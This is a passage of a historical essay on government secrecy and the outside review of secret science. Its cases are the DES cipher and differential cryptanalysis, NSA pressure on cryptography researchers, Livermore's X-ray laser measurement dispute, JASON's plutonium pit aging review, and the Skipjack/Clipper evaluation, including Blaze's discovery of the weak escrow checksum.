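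The critics were therefore right that the key was too short for a standard meant to last, but they exaggerated how fast it would fail. Hellman had told the workshop that computing costs dropped tenfold every five years. At that rate, the $20 million machine of 1977 would have cost about $8,000 in 1994, but Wiener's design works out at nearly $150,000 for a machine of the same speed. Most of the scientists the Senate staff consulted thought DES would be safe for at least five to ten years, and as far as outsiders can tell, it was safe for that long.

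Nobody needed a clearance to estimate the cost of breaking the cipher, because the key length was public and the remaining dispute was about chip prices. Secrecy hid the National Security Agency's preference for a weaker key, which was the best evidence on whether the National Bureau of Standards was getting disinterested advice.

### The tables and differential cryptanalysis

The trapdoor was harder to investigate. Everyone at the workshop could see that the tables were not random, and Tuchman agreed. He said IBM had spent 17 man-years on analysis without finding a shortcut. One participant who had studied the structure found no weakness in it, but thought it might resemble a structure that would hide a trapdoor. Most of the others accepted IBM's explanation that the pattern made the cipher stronger. Even Hellman, who wanted the classified material released, said DES was probably the best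 standard then available.

The evidence that eventually cleared the tables came from an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts two messages that differ in bits he has chosen, and follows the difference between them instead of the messages themselves. This works because the key drops out. If *a* and *b* are the two inputs and *k* the key bits, then

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

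So the attacker knows the difference going into a table without knowing the key. He cannot be sure what difference will come out, but some are more likely than others. Each input difference has 32 possible pairs of inputs, and there are sixteen possible output differences. An ideal table would spread the pairs evenly across them. In one of the DES tables, the input difference 110100 produces only eight of the sixteen output differences, and one of these accounts for eight of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who guesses it is right a quarter of the time.

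The attacker then links such guesses from one round to the next. If the final encrypted messages differ in the way he predicted, he has probably guessed the intermediate steps correctly and can work backwards to some bits of the key. Otherwise he tries another pair of messages. The cipher's designer can defend against this by making the whole chain so improbable that the attacker runs out of messages before he finds a pair that follows it.

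Coppersmith, who had worked on the tables at IBM, listed the rules his team used to do this. No output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so each table the difference passes through multiplies the attacker's chance by at most a quarter. Two inputs that differed in one bit had to give outputs that differed in at least two, which spreads a small difference to more tables in later rounds.

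The best route the rules left open goes through three neighbouring tables in every second round. Its chance of surviving one such round is

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234

The attacker can skip some rounds at either end, but still has to get through twelve, six of which involve the three tables. His chance of doing so is (35/8192)^6, or roughly 1 in 160 trillion. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, the Israeli cryptographers who published the attack, estimated that it would take about that many chosen messages. This caused some excitement because it is fewer than the 72 quadrillion possible keys. But an attacker can try keys on his own computer, whereas for this attack he must get the target's machine to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of text of his choosing, which nobody could do in practice.

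Biham and Shamir's first papers on differential cryptanalysis appeared in 1990 and 1991. Parts of the idea had appeared in 1988, when Bert den Boer broke FEAL, a four-round cipher proposed by the Japanese telephone company NTT. In 1994 Coppersmith revealed that IBM's team had known the technique by 1974 and called it the "T attack". After talks with the NSA, the team had decided that publishing its design criteria would reveal the technique and reduce the American lead over other countries in cryptography.

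Coppersmith was defending his own work and warned readers that he had strong opinions about it. But anyone can test his main claim without trusting him, by checking the published tables against his rules. A Stanford group had already deduced several of those rules in 1976. The check cannot rule out some other kind of trapdoor, though decades of public attacks have not revealed one.

The outsiders were wrong about the tables, and some of their proposed changes would have weakened the cipher. A Bell Labs researcher repeatedly asked for random tables, but his colleague Robert Morris correctly expected well-designed ones to be better. According to Wikipedia's *Data Encryption Standard*, the DES tables resisted differential cryptanalysis much better than random ones would have. The people asking for randomness had a sensible reason, since no one can hide a trapdoor in a table chosen at random.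 But they didn't know about differential cryptanalysis, so they couldn't weigh that protection against the risk of this attack.

The secrecy also did harm outside this dispute. In 1990 Sean Murphy used the same method to break the four-round FEAL cipher with only 20 chosen messages. FEAL's designers might have built a stronger cipher if they had known about the attack, which IBM had understood for years. The NSA, however, wanted the method kept secret so that foreign ciphers would stay weak.

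The closed group also missed linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui, an outsider, developed publicly in the early 1990s. This attack looks for approximate linear relations between a cipher's inputs and outputs. It needs less text than the differential attack, and the attacker does not have to choose the messages. One of IBM's rules gave partial protection against it. Coppersmith wrote that a stronger version of the rule would have been more useful, but that as far as he could remember, the team had not adopted it. The attack was still impractical against DES.

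### Warnings and secrecy orders

During the argument over DES, the government was also trying to influence what university cryptographers published. In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to host his group at a conference. Meyer warned that articles on cryptography might break arms export laws. Reporters found that he worked for the NSA, but the Senate staff study concluded that he had written on his own initiative.

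Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz. Hellman said he had earlier tried to avoid subjects that concerned the NSA, but its staff would not tell him which ones to avoid. Schwartz thought publication was legal and promised that the university would defend him, but added that it could not go to jail for him. He advised against letting the graduate students Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle present their papers, so Hellman presented them at the conference in October while the two students stood beside him on the stage.

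In 1978 the agency used a more direct method, the secrecy order, which forbids a patent applicant from disclosing the invention. One order covered the phasorphone, a voice scrambler for telephones and CB radios that would have cost about $100, far less than its competitors. According to Time, the NSA had offered the four inventors research contracts and then consultancies, and they had declined both.

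The agency was divided over the order. According to a declassified NSA document, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), neither the research directorate nor the one responsible for secure communications wanted to classify the device. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, wrote that it used "well-known, open-source techniques" and that it was too late for secrecy. The Operations directorate argued for classifying it. Wikipedia's *Invention Secrecy Act* reports that the inventors took their case to the press and the agency withdrew the order months later. Rosenblum's memo would have helped the inventors, but they could not quote it because it was secret.

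Another order went to George Davida, an associate professor at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on a device for generating streams of key bits. The patent that seems to have resulted credits a National Science Foundation grant, as another reader of Schneier's blog noticed. In June 1978, Higher Education Daily's *Universities, Researches Make Little from Patented Inventions* reported that the government had lifted the order the week before. A university official told a Senate subcommittee that the episode had left many questions about imposing such orders on academics.

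Both orders were short-lived. The Senate staff found no government harassment of scientists, but they did find that vague federal rules created an uncertainty "not conducive to creative scholarly work". That uncertainty did real harm, which is hard to measure because it consists mostly of papers that researchers never wrote.

### The NSA's case and voluntary review

Inman worried that foreign governments would adopt good published ciphers and that the United States would lose the ability to read their messages. Hellman himself acknowledged in his memo to Schwartz that this kind of secrecy had helped the Allies in the Second World War. Inman warned in his 1979 speech that unrestrained public discussion of cryptography could seriously damage intelligence gathering.

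Soon after becoming director, he had gone to California to ask academics why they were interested in cryptography, since in his experience the only buyers of encryption other than governments were drug dealers. They told him that businesses would need to protect their computers and that the government would not do it for them.

An internal panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek new legislation, or persuade researchers to cooperate. He first sought a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act, which automatically makes nuclear weapons data secret. The agency's own history describes his bill as "dead on arrival". Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, the Carter administration was concerned about academic freedom, and the First Amendment would have been an obstacle in any case.

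That left the NSA with persuasion. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education, an association of universities, recommended that researchers send cryptography papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes or a delay, and researchers could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told a meeting of scientists that they might face compulsory review of sensitive work if they did not accept some voluntary review.

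The review ran for about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Steven Aftergood, who studies government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, regards voluntary review as the best arrangement anyone has come up with for such cases. Researchers could learn of an objection before doing any damage, and the decision remained theirs. But an NSA reviewer would often have been unable to explain an objection without revealing classified information. The author then had to take the agency's word for it or ignore the request, much as Hellman had when he asked which subjects to avoid. Although the review let the NSA comment on academic papers, it told academics nothing more about the NSA's part in DES.

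The agency had more leverage over research funding. It already reviewed cryptography proposals for the National Science Foundation, which considered the NSA the only source of competent cryptological expertise in government. According to its own history, the agency approved a grant to Ron Rivest because his wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Rivest used the money in developing RSA, the system that later secured most encrypted internet traffic. When his colleague Leonard Adleman applied to the foundation in 1979, the NSA offered to fund the work instead. Adleman protested because he feared the work would be classified, and the foundation eventually funded him.

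Inman came to think the harm had been smaller than he expected. Few people outside governments wanted strong encryption at first, so less foreign traffic became unreadable. After seeing thieves take parts of the F-35 fighter's design from poorly protected computers, he said that today he would want to know how quickly academics could make their encryption systems available. Hellman now thinks that during the dispute he listened to his ego when he should have been working out what was right.

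### From the Corson report to Directive 189

By the early 1980s the argument had spread beyond cryptography. The Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology. Physics Today reported that officials used export controls and a 1981 change to the Atomic Energy Act to keep dozens of unclassified papers out of conferences that foreigners attended. Some professional societies began to censor themselves.

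The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the problem. A panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported in 1982. It found that much technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the loss. It therefore recommended no restrictions on most academic work, but allowed for limits short of classification in a few narrow "gray areas".

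The administration responded with National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), which sets a simpler rule than the panel's. An agency that wants to control the results of federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories must classify them, and it must decide whether to do so before it awards the grant. If the agency does not classify the work, it may not restrict how researchers carry it out or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

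Under this rule, scientists know before they begin whether their work is restricted, which Hellman and Davida had not known. The rule also makes officials responsible for a formal decision. The exception is wide, however, because statutes authorize both export controls and the secrecy of nuclear weapons data. Under the directive, agencies must also periodically review existing grants for possible classification, so a project that starts in the open may later be classified. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive and in the memorandum that accompanied it to Cabinet officers. The Defense Department nonetheless reaffirmed the policy years later in a memorandum that the Association of American Universities published as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

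The rule would not have opened the DES tables to inspection. The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. It excludes industrial design and anything that its owners keep secret for proprietary or national security reasons, and IBM's tables were excluded on all three grounds. The rule also did not require the NSA to explain the ciphers it recommended, and with Skipjack in 1993, the agency kept even the algorithm secret.

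## 1980 to 2007: weapons tests judged by cleared scientists

Most critics of fallout policy and of DES worked without the secret evidence, but some critics in weapons physics held security clearances and could read the results of secret tests. They sometimes concluded that the people running the tests were wrong. Whether their criticism did any good depended on who employed them, what they could measure themselves and how much they could tell the public.

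### Measuring a laser that destroys itself

During the 1980s Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons, tried to build a laser powered by a nuclear bomb. X-rays from the explosion would excite the atoms in a thin rod, which would emit an intense X-ray beam along its length just before the blast destroyed it. Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* describes a plan, leaked to a magazine in 1981, for one bomb to power some 50 rods, each aimed at a different missile hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Edward Teller, who had helped found the laboratory and led the development of the hydrogen bomb, promoted the idea in Washington with his protégé Lowell Wood. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the missile-defense programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and Teller wanted the X-ray laser at its centre.

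The laser's value as a weapon depended on its brightness, the power it delivers per unit of solid angle. If a beam of power *P* spreads over a small angle *θ*, measured in radians, its brightness *B* and the intensity *I* that reaches a target at distance *R* are roughly

*B* = 4*P* / π*θ*² and *I* = *B* / *R*²

A beam that spreads by one ten-thousandth of a radian is 100 metres wide when it reaches a missile 1,000 kilometres away. Halving the spread would make the beam four times as intense there. If the scientists measured ten times the true power, they would overstate the brightness tenfold.

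They had to make this measurement underground in Nevada during a nuclear explosion, and in March 1983 the sensors failed altogether. *SDI Program* (1986), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), lists the instruments. Spectrometers recorded the colour of the laser light and an imaging device recorded the size of the beam, but a single instrument measured both the total power and the timing, by monitoring beryllium mirrors that the beam struck. The bomb also heated these mirrors, and hot mirrors could give off their own signal. Unless the scientists calibrated the mirrors separately, they could not tell how much of the reading came from the laser.

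George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist, pointed this out in a memo soon after an apparently successful test in December 1983. Los Alamos, the rival weapons laboratory, could check the problem by experiment because it ran its own nuclear tests. In August 1984 its scientists added a laser to one of these tests, measured the output by different methods and saw little or no sign of lasing. Livermore announced a much brighter beam after a test in March 1985. Los Alamos then calibrated the mirrors in another of its tests and found that oxygen in them glowed when heated, which produced a false signal.

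Livermore's managers went ahead with their next test anyway. In November 1985, the Los Angeles Times editorial *Shadow Over 'Star Wars'* put the test's cost at $30 million and called for a halt until the laboratory had fixed the measuring equipment, which would have taken six months to a year. It added that other Livermore scientists had reviewed the results internally and agreed with Los Alamos. GAO saw no need for a delay, and the laboratory did change some of the equipment, replacing the old mirrors with hydrogen gas. The test took place on 28 December 1985 and, according to Hecht, showed that the beam was dimmer than Livermore had thought.

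Los Alamos was therefore right about the brightness. If it had only re-analysed Livermore's readings, it could have suspected the mirrors but could not have offered a better figure. To get one, it needed to replicate the experiment with its own explosions and detectors.

Outsiders still cannot settle whether the early devices worked as lasers at all. Los Alamos managers had doubted it, but none of the critics GAO interviewed doubted it. Hecht thinks the programme can reasonably claim the first X-ray laser, although the results may never appear in the open literature. In Discover's *X-ray Dreams*, the programme's last manager says only that the tests produced a robust beam.

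The unclassified account left unclear how the measuring device could give doubtful readings without having a design flaw. The Energy Department, which owned the laboratory, told Congress that there had been no "design flaw". It also said that the laser pulse interacted strongly with the device, which had led scientists to question whether the quoted power was correct. GAO agreed that there was no flaw "as such" but wrote that it could not explain why in an unclassified document.

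### Woodruff's unsent letters

The measurement had to be corrected, and so did the optimistic account that senior officials had already heard. Roy Woodruff, the Livermore associate director responsible for the laser, tried several times to give them a more cautious one. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) traces what happened to each attempt.

| Claim | Woodruff's objection | What happened |
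|---|---|---|
| Teller to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, December 1983: three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and the laser was ready for engineering | The agreement was "solid qualitative", many physics questions remained and the laser was not ready | Woodruff drafted a letter but did not send it. He circulated a status memo in January and met Keyworth in February |
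| Teller to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, December 1984: one device the size of an executive desk could potentially destroy the whole Soviet land-based missile force | "Not impossible, but very unlikely" | Woodruff drafted a letter but did not send it. He briefed Nitze for two hours and left nothing in writing |
| Teller to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, December 1984: a far brighter laser might be possible in principle within a few years | Too optimistic for what was still a theoretical concept | Woodruff wrote no letter. He met two of McFarlane's staff, but they did not discuss the laser |
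| Wood to William Casey, director of the CIA, April 1985: nuclear tests had achieved a certain laser energy and efficiency | The tests had not achieved them | Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey |

Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, had told Woodruff that he preferred the two letters not be sent. He told GAO that Keyworth, a physicist, knew Teller to be a "technical optimist" and would not misread him. He said he had no quarrel with the technical content of the Nitze letter, but it also discussed funding, which was supposed to go through the Energy Department. Woodruff's employer stopped these letters. Classification was not the obstacle, because all the intended readers had access to the secret.

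Wood based his briefing to Casey on results that Livermore later found to be incorrect, and his figures changed that summer. In February 1986 a House committee asked Batzel about Teller's desk-sized device, and he said there were "no data at this stage of the game" to support it. He told GAO there were none refuting it either. George Miller, who had taken over Woodruff's job, said in 1988 that the laser was not ready for engineering "then or now".

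That is fairly strong support for Woodruff's technical judgement, but his own record was less clear-cut. In his January 1984 memo he described two of the three factors as being in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, which is at least as favourable as the phrase he had objected to in Teller's letter. Within weeks of Teller's letters of December 1984, Woodruff and his colleagues were also citing the much higher brightness goal in presentations, though without a date for reaching it. Part of the trouble was that the scientists, GAO found, had never agreed how close a result had to be to a prediction, 80% or any other figure, to count as "quantitative" agreement.

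The auditors compared what Teller and Wood had told officials with what the laboratory's managers had told the same people, and accepted the managers' statements as the standard without checking whether they were accurate. If both had been too optimistic, this method would have shown only that they agreed. The auditors also asked Livermore scientists whether the disputed statements were accurate, and got no consistent answer. Representative Pete Stark called the investigation "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and demanded a retraction. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), GAO refused.

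The Energy Department's own inquiry was less independent. The department gave it to John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and George Dacey, president of Sandia, another of the department's weapons laboratories. They found that Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had spoken as individuals. Dacey judged that Batzel had acted within his rights, but conceded that the record would have been more complete with Woodruff's views in writing. Foster reported that the officials who had heard the claims did not feel misled. They may well have been right, but they were poorly placed to judge because they had heard only one side of a secret dispute.

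In public, secrecy helped the laboratory's management. In October 1985 *Science* reported that Livermore's monitoring equipment had been badly calibrated. The Los Angeles Times' *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab* reported that officials there said they could not comment on the article's accuracy because much of the research was secret, but said the laboratory was satisfied with the programme's progress. The scientist in the headline was Woodruff, who denied at the time that his resignation had anything to do with the *Science* article, and later told a congressman that he had resigned over what he saw as insupportable claims by Teller and Wood.

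A week after GAO's 1988 report came out, Energy Secretary John Herrington visited Livermore. He told reporters he did not favour scientists taking opposite sides in public if it damaged the laboratory, and that the dispute should be "fought out inside the lab". The Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public* reports Woodruff's reply that his job was to give technical assessments, whoever used them. By then Woodruff had put his house up for sale in case his position became untenable, and other cleared scientists could hardly miss the risk of following his example.

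### The physicists' study of directed-energy weapons

The American Physical Society, the main professional body for American physicists, had meanwhile set up a review outside the laboratories' chain of command. It proposed the study to Keyworth in 1984, and he and the head of SDI agreed to give the panel access to classified material. The chairmen were Nicolaas Bloembergen, who had won a Nobel Prize for work on lasers, and Kumar Patel, who had invented the carbon dioxide laser. The panel studied every kind of beam that might destroy a missile, including particle beams and lasers not powered by a bomb.

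The panel took almost a year to assemble and 18 months to do its work. Government reviewers then held the report for about seven months while they removed classified material. The report came out on 23 April 1987. Its main conclusion was that the weapons needed performance far beyond existing technology, and that deciding whether they could ever work would take at least a decade of research (Park 1987, *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*).

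The panel could publish how far some of the weapons fell short. Free-electron lasers, which produce light from a beam of fast electrons, needed at least a hundredfold improvement. The panel was less specific about the X-ray laser, but said scientists still had to validate many of the physical concepts before anyone could evaluate its use in missile defense. Teller had told the White House more than three years earlier that the physics was essentially done.

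The panel also made an argument that readers could follow without classified information. Damaging a satellite's delicate optics takes much less energy than destroying a missile, and a satellite follows a predictable orbit, so an attacker knows where to aim. An X-ray laser, if it worked, might therefore be more useful for attacking a space-based defense than for providing one.

According to Park, the only technical challenge to the report came from Wood and from Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, both SDI scientists, who had access to it during the seven-month delay. Its supporters outside government had to wait. Park ran the society's Washington office and was defending its work, so his view that the report survived the challenge deserves somewhat less weight. The delay also mattered because the research continued in the meantime. Funding for the X-ray laser peaked in 1987, and the weapon programme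 ended the following year.

Unlike Los Alamos, the panel had no measurements of its own. Its advantage was that the physicists' society had organised it, and neither Livermore nor SDI could withhold its conclusion. In 1993 the government used much the same arrangement for its secret Skipjack cipher, letting cleared outsiders examine it and publish their verdict.

### How long plutonium cores last

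The best-known success of cleared review concerns the pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that conventional explosives compress the pit to start a chain reaction, and the energy from this first stage, or primary, sets off the fusion stage. If the primary produces too little energy, the fusion stage fails completely. As plutonium decays, it damages the surrounding metal and leaves a little helium behind, so designers worried that primaries with old pits might produce too little energy.

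A pit's lifetime therefore depends on margin, which is roughly the energy that the primary has to spare. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) defines the lifetime as the point at which aging causes an unacceptable loss of margin, which differs from weapon to weapon. The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so nobody could determine a pit's lifetime by exploding an old weapon. Instead, scientists measured the properties of plutonium from old pits and from new metal made to age faster, for example by adding an isotope that decays more quickly (Martz and Schwartz, 2003). They then used computer models to estimate how the changes would affect each design.

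Livermore and Los Alamos both studied how long plutonium pits last, starting in 1997. Earlier estimates had put the lifetime at 45 to 60 years. The laboratories' first results raised it to at least 85, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that publishes on weapons policy. Their studies were classified, so Congress required a review by JASON, a group of academic scientists with clearances who advise the government and who had already examined the X-ray laser in 1985. JASON concluded that most types of pit would last at least 100 years and that the rest had "mitigations either proposed or being implemented", according to the official announcement quoted by Lewis (2006), an arms-control specialist.

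The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that runs the weapons programme, announced the results on 29 November 2006. Anyone could read JASON's short unclassified summary. The results mattered to policy at once because long-lived pits weakened the case for new weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists' *New from JASON* observed. The laboratories would probably have had more work if pits wore out quickly, so they had no obvious motive to invent this finding.

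Later work has mostly supported it. Livermore found no unexpected problems in plutonium artificially aged up to the equivalent of 150 years. Pat Allen, who led that study, nonetheless called the 2006 report "a work in progress", in remarks reproduced by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation. Allen wanted to keep testing naturally aged samples in case performance fell off suddenly at some age. JASON had also asked for further research.

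The headline figure also covered less than many readers assumed. JASON (2019) notes that the earlier review covered the effect of aging plutonium on the primary in a majority of pit designs. The review therefore did not establish that every part of every pit would last a century. The published summary left the details to the classified report, so readers could not compare the margins of different weapons or examine the measurements.

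Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had seen more. In Physics Today's *Concerns about aging plutonium drive need for new weapon cores*, Terry Wallace, then director of Los Alamos, says "we disagree significantly" and notes that plutonium also interacts with other components. Siegfried Hecker, a plutonium expert and former Los Alamos director, says that scientists at the two laboratories disagreed but came under pressure to reach a consensus that JASON could review. He adds that key questions stayed open and that research on aging then declined dramatically. He thinks a later reinterpretation of underground experiments suggests that the estimates should be revised.

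Los Alamos makes pits and has an interest in replacing them, which is a reason to treat Wallace's objection with caution but does not refute it. Hecker's complaint is more worrying for the review. Rivalry between the two laboratories had exposed the bad mirrors in the X-ray laser tests. If managers pressed the laboratories to settle their differences before JASON arrived, the reviewers missed some of the disagreements that would have helped them decide where to look, and no one could have learned this from the public summary.

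Publication also depended on the sponsor's goodwill, which declined in 2026. JASON finished another full study that March. According to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, the study's conclusions may complicate NNSA's case for giving priority to large-scale pit production, which Congress has set at 80 a year. Even the summary marked "unclassified" carries a notice limiting it to NNSA and its contractors. One public copy of the summary is readable, but officials removed the text from another copy, provided in July 2026, under the freedom-of-information exemption for internal government deliberations.

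### An inquiry MIT could not finish

In June 1997 the Pentagon flew a sensor past a mock warhead and several decoys to test whether missile-defense software could tell them apart. Nira Schwartz, a former engineer at TRW, the company that wrote the software, accused TRW of exaggerating what the software could do. The Pentagon asked a panel of cleared experts to review her accusation. Some of them came from Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research centre that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs for the government.

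The panel judged that the software was well designed and worked properly. Congress's auditors later found that the panel had not processed the raw flight data. It had relied on data that the contractors had already selected and processed, so it could neither confirm nor refute the claim that the software had picked out the warhead. Although its members had clearances and expertise, they lacked independent data of the kind Los Alamos had used to challenge Livermore.

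Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, then accused the Lincoln scientists of helping to cover up the problem. Universities normally investigate such charges themselves, and in 2002 the professor who conducted MIT's preliminary inquiry recommended a full investigation. But the evidence was classified, and the Pentagon would not give MIT access to it. At the end of 2004 MIT announced that it could not proceed. In 2006 it agreed to leave the matter to investigators working under the Defense Department, which had sponsored the test.

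MIT's own inquiry therefore ended without a finding. This was unfair to Postol, who could not get his university to test the charge, and to the Lincoln scientists, who spent years under an accusation of misconduct that their employer could not resolve.

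## 1993 to 2015: a secret cipher, a flawed standard and an open competition

Outsiders still cannot see most of the evidence that reviewers of the X-ray laser and the plutonium cores saw. Encryption is easier to check, because a cipher runs on an ordinary computer and the US government eventually published the designs it had recommended. The government tried three arrangements. It kept a cipher called Skipjack secret but let five outsiders examine it. It published a random-number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG without explaining where two of its constants came from. It chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES, in an open competition.

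### Five reviewers for a secret cipher

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES. Matt Blaze, who was then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, writes in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the government feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly drew up a replacement. The government announced this replacement, the Clipper chip, in April 1993. The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, an NSA cipher, and sent a short block of data at the start of each call. Under an arrangement called key escrow, officials who intercepted a call could recover its key from this block with the help of two agencies that each held part of the chip's own key.

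The NSA classified Skipjack as Secret because anyone who knew the cipher could have built a phone that worked with Clipper phones but gave officials no way to decrypt its calls. The design also used techniques from ciphers that protected classified data. To reassure buyers, the president promised that respected outside experts would see the details and publish their findings. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards, invited eleven people, who would need security clearances, and six declined.

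The five who accepted were well qualified, though some had ties to the project or its sponsor. David Maher was working on AT&T's Clipper phone at the time (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993, *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*). Walter Tuchman had led IBM's work on DES, whose design principles IBM had kept secret at the NSA's request. Experts who distrusted secret ciphers were probably less willing to apply for a clearance, so the refusals may have tilted the panel further in the project's favor.

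The panel met for three days in June and three in July, and dated its report 28 July. The reviewers said NSA staff had been forthcoming. Skipjack's designer explained the reasons for each feature, and the head of the agency's evaluation team described the team's attempts to break the cipher.

Most of the panel's own tests were fairly simple. Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University used a Cray supercomputer at the NSA to check whether the cipher's output looked random or was correlated with the key or the message. NSA staff helped with the programming, and Martin Hellman, the leading critic of DES, suggested some tests. The panel tried two suspicious keys, one all zeros and the other all ones, and looked for a symmetry that halves the work of searching for a DES key. Denning also studied differential cryptanalysis, and the panel concluded that it would take at least as long as trying every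 key.

A cipher can pass statistical tests like these and still contain a weakness that its designer hid. The reviewers acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many person-years, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested Skipjack. Dozens of the agency's analysts had tried to break it, many for at least a year. The panel concluded that there was "no significant risk" of a shortcut attack, but it relied heavily on the NSA's account of its own work.

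The panel also concluded that for the next 30 to 40 years nobody was likely to break Skipjack by trying every key, and readers could check its reasoning. Skipjack's key has 80 bits, 24 more than a DES key, so there are 2^24, or about 17 million, times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, the cost of breaking Skipjack will take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years to fall to the 1993 cost of breaking DES.

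The arithmetic is right, but the inference depends on DES having been safe in 1993, and the panel's only evidence for that was that nobody had demonstrated otherwise. Wiener published his design for a $1 million DES-breaking machine soon afterwards. Under the panel's assumption about costs, an equally fast machine for Skipjack would have cost about $64 million by 2020, which a government could afford. Critics could make this objection without a clearance because the panel had published its assumptions.

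### The 16-bit checksum

The panel was supposed to review the whole escrow system, and NSA staff had briefed it on the parts around the cipher. But some of these were unfinished, so the reviewers left them for a later, final report. In April 1994 Blaze described a serious flaw in one of the parts they had deferred.

He found it without seeing the classified details. NSA staff had visited Bell Laboratories to answer questions, and with their consent he and a colleague, Steve Bellovin, posted a factual summary online. The agency then invited him to its headquarters, let him take home samples of a plug-in computer card that contained the Clipper chip's functions, and agreed that he could publish his results. Most critics of Clipper were making political arguments or asking how Skipjack worked, which was secret. Blaze asked what stopped people from using the cipher while withholding the data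 that officials needed, a question he could investigate with the hardware.

The receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it received a valid block of escrow data. It could not verify the encrypted key inside the block because it did not have the sender's chip key, so it relied on a checksum, a short number calculated from other data so that the receiver can detect alterations.

The checksum had only 16 bits, so a meaningless block had one chance in 65,536 (2^16) of passing. That is good protection against accidental errors, but a cheat could keep trying blocks until one passed, and a computer gets through 65,536 attempts quickly. Blaze called the check "a very low barrier even in 1993". A 64-bit checksum would have required about 280 trillion times as many attempts. The short checksum let people use the NSA's strong cipher while preventing officials from reading their calls.

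NIST (1994) replied that the basic design objective "was met", since the technology gave users very secure communications and still allowed lawful wiretaps. That was true when people used the chip as intended, but the check existed to deal with those who did not.

Clipper would probably have failed anyway. Blaze himself thinks so, because it required special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free, and because the database of keys would have been an attractive target. His finding is still useful to compare with the panel's work. The reviewers had clearances, briefings and the full design, and they reported on the cipher. Blaze had a working device, more time and permission to publish, and he found the problem in the system around the cipher.

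### Skipjack in public

The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. Eli Biham, Adi Shamir and three colleagues circulated their first observations the next day, "after several hours of analysis", as they wrote in a follow-up note (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*). They soon found that a personal computer could have broken the cipher in seconds if the NSA had left out three of its 320 exclusive-or operations.

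Biham, Biryukov and Shamir's best-known attack on Skipjack used a new variant of differential cryptanalysis. Instead of looking for unusually likely differences between messages, as the ordinary method does, they looked for differences that could never occur. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005) is the full version of a paper they presented in 1999.

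Skipjack divides each block into four words and scrambles it in 32 rounds. If two blocks differ only in their second word before round 5, they cannot differ only in their first word after round 28, whatever the key. An attacker can therefore take a pair of encrypted messages, rule out every key that would imply this impossible result, and try the keys that remain.

The attack takes about 2^78 steps against a version with 31 rounds, compared with 2^80 for trying every key. It is four times faster but still far too slow to be practical, and it requires at least 17 billion messages chosen by the attacker. Against all 32 rounds, crossing off keys takes longer than trying them all.

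The panel was therefore right about the full cipher, as far as anyone has shown in public, and right that Skipjack's strength did not depend on secrecy. But its report did not include the size of the safety margin, which was only one round against this attack. The reviewers could hardly have found that in 1993, because nobody had yet published a general method for building long impossible differentials, though analysts at the NSA may have known of one. Had the cipher been public from the start, outsiders could have kept testing it as their methods improved, whereas the panel's verdict stayed the same for five years.

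### Two constants and a possible secret

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess. Computers usually collect a small amount of physical randomness and use a program called a pseudorandom number generator to stretch it into many numbers. Anyone who learns the generator's internal state can calculate the numbers that follow, including any used as secret keys.

The NSA supplied one such generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, for American standards in the early 2000s. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Adding *s* copies of a point *P* together gives another point on the curve, written *sP*. A computer can quickly calculate *sP* from *s* and *P*, but there is no known practical way to recover *s* from *P* and *sP*.

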